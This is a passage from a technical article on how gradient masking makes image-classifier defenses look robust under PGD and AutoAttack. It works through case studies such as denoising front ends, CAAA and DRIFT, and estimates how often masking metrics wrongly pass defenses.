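| Bilateral | 61.20 | 39.39 | 36.61 | 36.48 |
| Sense | 60.61 | 39.91 | 34.19 | 33.84 |

MD alone removes most of PGD's error but still leaves defenses with up to 8.6 points more accuracy than AutoAttack does. The MD ensemble is about as strong as AutoAttack. Across the study's 17 defenses, it never improved on AutoAttack by more than 0.40 points, and on two it did slightly worse. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a reason to distrust PGD and the five warning signs, but little reason to distrust AutoAttack, which already attacks each wrong class separately.

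The cosine flagged both Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, but the one-pixel example suggests that it detected irregularities in the loss surface and not the imbalance itself. Ma and colleagues attribute the imbalance to label smoothing and to training that stops perturbing an image once the loss reaches a threshold. Neither necessarily makes the surface irregular, so a smoother network with the same imbalance might well pass.

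### A front end that also fools AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Leonid Boytsov, Ameya Joshi and Filipe Condessa placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, so it adds a correction to the image instead of producing a new one. Every part is differentiable, and engineers normally use skip connections to help gradients flow. They kept the classifier fixed and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one pass through the data and with a tiny learning rate.

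The resulting network behaved almost exactly as before on normal images and resisted gradient attacks. The random ensembles pick one of three such networks each time they run. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column gives accuracy under PGD with an approximate gradient that leaves out the front end.

| Model | No attack | PGD | Square Attack | PGD ignoring the front end |
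|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91 | 0 | 1 | – |
| One network with front end | 91 | 88 | 1 | 0 |
| Three networks at random | 92 | 2 | 76 | – |
| Three at random, with front ends | 91 | 89 | 74 | 3 |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. Random selection doesn't stop PGD, but it stops Square Attack because an apparent improvement may come from the selection of a different network rather than from the attack's change to the input. The combination resists both attacks. None of these models is robust, since the attack in the last column defeats every one that has a front end.

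Boytsov and colleagues built their highest-scoring ensemble from classifiers that already had some adversarial training, at a budget of 2/255. The ensemble classified 94.4% of unmodified images correctly. Both APGD attacks, with gradients averaged over repeated runs, reduced its accuracy to 92.4%, and Square Attack lowered it only to 90.8%. The researchers had to add Square Attack themselves because AutoAttack's setting for random defenses runs only gradient attacks.

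The attack that exposed the ensemble relied on the front end's output being close to its input. Adversarial examples created on the classifiers without the front ends reduced the complete ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. This attack takes little skill, but the attacker has to know that the front end is there.

Random selection alone does not explain the failure, because AutoAttack can handle a random ensemble whose members have useful gradients. When the researchers built ensembles from three different architectures without front ends, their accuracy under AutoAttack was slightly below the individual networks' average accuracy under PGD (29% versus 30% at the lowest training budget, for example).

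#### Would a metric have caught it?

The researchers computed no masking metric. The closest they came was to check for numerical problems by recording the gradients during a 50-step PGD attack on 500 images. They found no infinite or undefined values, and only 10% to 30% of the values were below 0.01 in size, so the defense would have passed a check for vanishing gradients. The gradients with the front end had more extreme values than those of an ordinary network, by a factor of 10 to 100, but the researchers saw no apparent anomaly.

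The cosine might have done better. A function can stay close to its input while its slope varies wildly, as with

f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(5000x)

On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this changes a pixel by at most a quarter of one brightness step. But the function's slope, 1 + 5 · cos(5000x), ranges from −4 to 6 and is negative for about 44% of inputs. If the front end did this to every pixel independently, gradients at two different points would agree in sign barely more than half the time, and their cosine similarity would be close to zero.

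Nobody has shown that the real front ends work this way, and a front end that consistently turned the gradient in the same wrong direction would pass. The code is public, so this would be simple to test. If the cosine is low for a single network with a front end, that would be the clearest case so far of a masking metric detecting what AutoAttack misses in an ensemble of such networks.

The researchers knew of only one earlier case in which a special training method had made a fully differentiable convolutional network more resistant to PGD. The method was training with differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. They cite two studies, including *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021). In that case, the effect appeared only on handwritten digits and at low accuracy.

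#### A defense that reinforces the attacker's answer

AutoAttack has also overestimated the robustness of defenses that use no randomness. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) tested one called CAAA, which adjusts each image before classifying it to make the network more confident in its first guess. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, CAAA appeared to raise accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.5% to 75.5%.

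The researchers then created adversarial examples on the network without CAAA and tested the defended version on them. Its accuracy was about 52.5%, the same as without the defense, because CAAA only made the network more confident in the wrong answer. Square Attack alone had left accuracy at 78.5%, higher than AutoAttack did, so comparing the two would not have raised suspicion. RayS, the black-box attack that uses only the predicted label, did reveal the problem by reducing accuracy to 60.1%.

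### Healthy gradients as evidence of robustness

Some researchers now report gradient statistics to show that their defense doesn't mask gradients. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) places one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of an existing classifier. The filters are trained so that the gradients through them point in different directions. An attack optimized against one filter should therefore fail against the others.

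To rule out masking, Guesmi and Shafique measured gradients on ImageNet photographs with a vision transformer. The median gradient norm was 1.67, and 90% of the norms were between 0.44 and 5.72, so the gradients neither vanished nor exploded. Guesmi and Shafique then compared the slope of the loss that the gradient predicts in random directions with the slope they measured by moving the image slightly in those directions. The median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on the size of the move. They conclude that the gradients are informative.

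The norms do make saturation unlikely. The second check shows much less than it seems to. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colors has 150,528 values. Along a random direction of length 1, the slope is typically the gradient's norm divided by the square root of that number:

1.67 / √150,528 ≈ 0.004

The differences they measured are larger than this, so a gradient of zero would have passed the comparison about as well as the gradient they tested. Moving the image along the gradient, as Slope does, would be a far stricter check.

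Their plot of the loss surface has a similar weakness. It looks smooth and almost flat along two random directions, but only extends to a distance of 3/255. Spread over the image's 150,528 values, that distance changes each value by about a hundredth of a brightness step, while the attacker may change each by four. Zhang and colleagues found the spikes in the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense by plotting the loss toward a known adversarial example.

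In the same work, a ResNet with DRIFT kept 53.8% accuracy under PGD with gradients averaged over several runs, but only 3.7% without the two training terms that make the filters' gradients disagree. Nearly all of the measured robustness therefore comes from making gradients harder to use, which may or may not remove adversarial examples.

The accuracy also depends on how many random samples the attacker averages at each step. For the vision transformer at a budget of 4/255, it was 57.6% with five samples, 44.4% with ten and 38.6% with 20. The main results use five. Because there are only four filters, an attacker could compute the gradient through each one and average them exactly, with less computation than five random samples take. The steady decline suggests that this would lower accuracy further. The healthy gradient statistics provide almost no evidence about how much real robustness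 DRIFT has, though the decline doesn't prove that it has none.

Kulkarni and Weng made a more thorough case for their own defense, which switches off the parts of a network that matter least for the class it first predicts. They reported that the loss surface was smooth across the whole budget, that more attack steps lowered accuracy, and that Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack. These results are evidence against severe masking, but AutoAttack still overstated the defense's benefit. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18, one version of the defense gained 2.3 points under AutoAttack, but only 0.9 when an image had to survive all nine of the researchers' attacks to count as robust.

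### How much a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on how common gradient masking is and how often the metric is wrong. As a made-up example, suppose 30% of 1,000 new defenses mask their gradients, and a metric catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the other 700.

| | Masked | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 70 | 310 |
| Passed | 60 | 630 | 690 |

Of the 690 defenses that pass, 60 are masked. That is about 9%, down from 30%, which is a useful improvement and would help an evaluator choose what to attack first. But an evaluator who stopped there would accept all 60 masked defenses. These would probably rank high enough to do harm, since masking inflates accuracy under simple attacks, as it did for Feature Scatter.

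The assumed catch rate is not unreasonably low. In Gomes's study, the FGSM-PGD cosine separated all six masked defenses from the sound ones, but with only six cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, about 16% of the defenses that passed would be masked.

The calculation also assumes that designers build their defenses without looking at the metric. Once the metric is standard, they will compute it during development and change whatever fails. Suppose each designer can try several variants of a defense and submits the first that passes, and that each variant's result is independent of the others.

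| Designers' behavior | Masked defenses that pass | Sound defenses that pass | Masked share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60 | 630 | 9% |
| Up to five variants | 202 | 700 | 22% |
| Up to ten variants | 268 | 700 | 28% |
| Masked defenses tuned until all pass, sound ones tested once | 300 | 630 | 32% |

With five attempts, a masked defense has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of passing at least once. With ten, a pass provides almost no information about whether the defense is sound. In the last row, a pass is weak evidence that the defense is masked, because only sound defenses still fail. Real variants of one defense resemble each other, so their results would not be independent, and the metric would probably lose its value more slowly. But designers can do better than random attempts, for instance by adding a term like GradAlign's to the training loss.

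This can happen without dishonesty, since a designer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the best PGD accuracy and an acceptable cosine seems to be following good practice. An outside evaluator could limit the effect by computing a metric that the designer didn't use during development, but this works only until designers start using that metric too.

The same selection weakens AutoAttack, since designers can also run it during development and discard the defenses it breaks. But when AutoAttack breaks a defense, the result can't be a false alarm. Designers have a much harder time selecting against an adaptive attack that someone else creates after the defense is finished, because they can't run it in advance.
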